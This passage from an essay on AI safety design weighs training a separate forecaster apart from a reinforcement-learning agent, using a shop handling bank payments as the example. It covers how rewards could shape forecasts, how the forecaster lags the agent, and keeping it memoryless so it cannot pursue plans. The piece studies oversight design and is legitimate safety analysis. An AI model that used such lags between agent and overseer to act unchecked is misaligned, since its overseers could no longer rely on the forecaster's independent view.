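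This distinction may be hard to maintain in practice. A company whose forecaster performs badly will change the design and keep what seems to work, which also selects forecasters by their results. This selection is far weaker than reinforcement learning, because a company may redesign its forecaster a few times a year, while training can adjust it millions of times. But over many product generations, it changes forecasters in the same direction.

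If the agent is trained by reinforcement learning on the outcomes of its actions, a single network that outputs both actions and forecasts violates the ban, because every reward also adjusts the weights that produce the forecasts. Joint training violates it too, unless the agent's rewards never affect the forecaster's weights. A forecaster copied from the finished agent would start with any tendencies those rewards had produced. But the ban concerns how outcomes affect the forecaster's training, not where its information comes from, so the shop could still show a separately trained forecaster the agent's activations or give it an extracted world model as additional evidence.

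### What the separation costs

A separately trained forecaster learns more slowly about a changing world. Suppose the shop moves to a new bank in January, and the new bank approves far more charges after a timeout. An agent that trains on the results of its work may learn this within days. The forecaster won't learn it from training until its next training run, perhaps in June. Until then, the agent will foresee double charges that the forecaster doesn't expect. Banning on-policy training creates this gap even if the two systems are equally capable.

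The shop can narrow the gap by including recent bank records in each query, so that the forecaster reads about the new bank without training on it. But Bengio and colleagues designed their forecaster to keep no memory between queries, which makes it harder for the forecaster to pursue a plan over time. Records influenced by its earlier forecasts would give it a little memory.

Knowledge that the agent cannot explain is harder to replace. An agent that has processed millions of payments may recognise a risky change from a combination of details that nobody has named. A forecaster that shares the agent's network would have this ability automatically, but a separate one would have to learn it from the same records or extract it from the agent. Researchers have so far demonstrated such extraction only in very small environments.

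How much this matters depends on how the shop trains its agent. If the agent never trains on the results of its work in the shop, it gains no private knowledge this way, and the forecaster can read everything the agent reads. Keeping the two separate then has little downside, and it makes the forecaster's mistakes more independent of the agent's. If the agent learns continuously from outcomes, the forecaster falls further behind with each update. The shop could limit this gap by updating the agent only as often as it retrains the forecaster, and by adding the records the agent learned from to the forecaster's next dataset.
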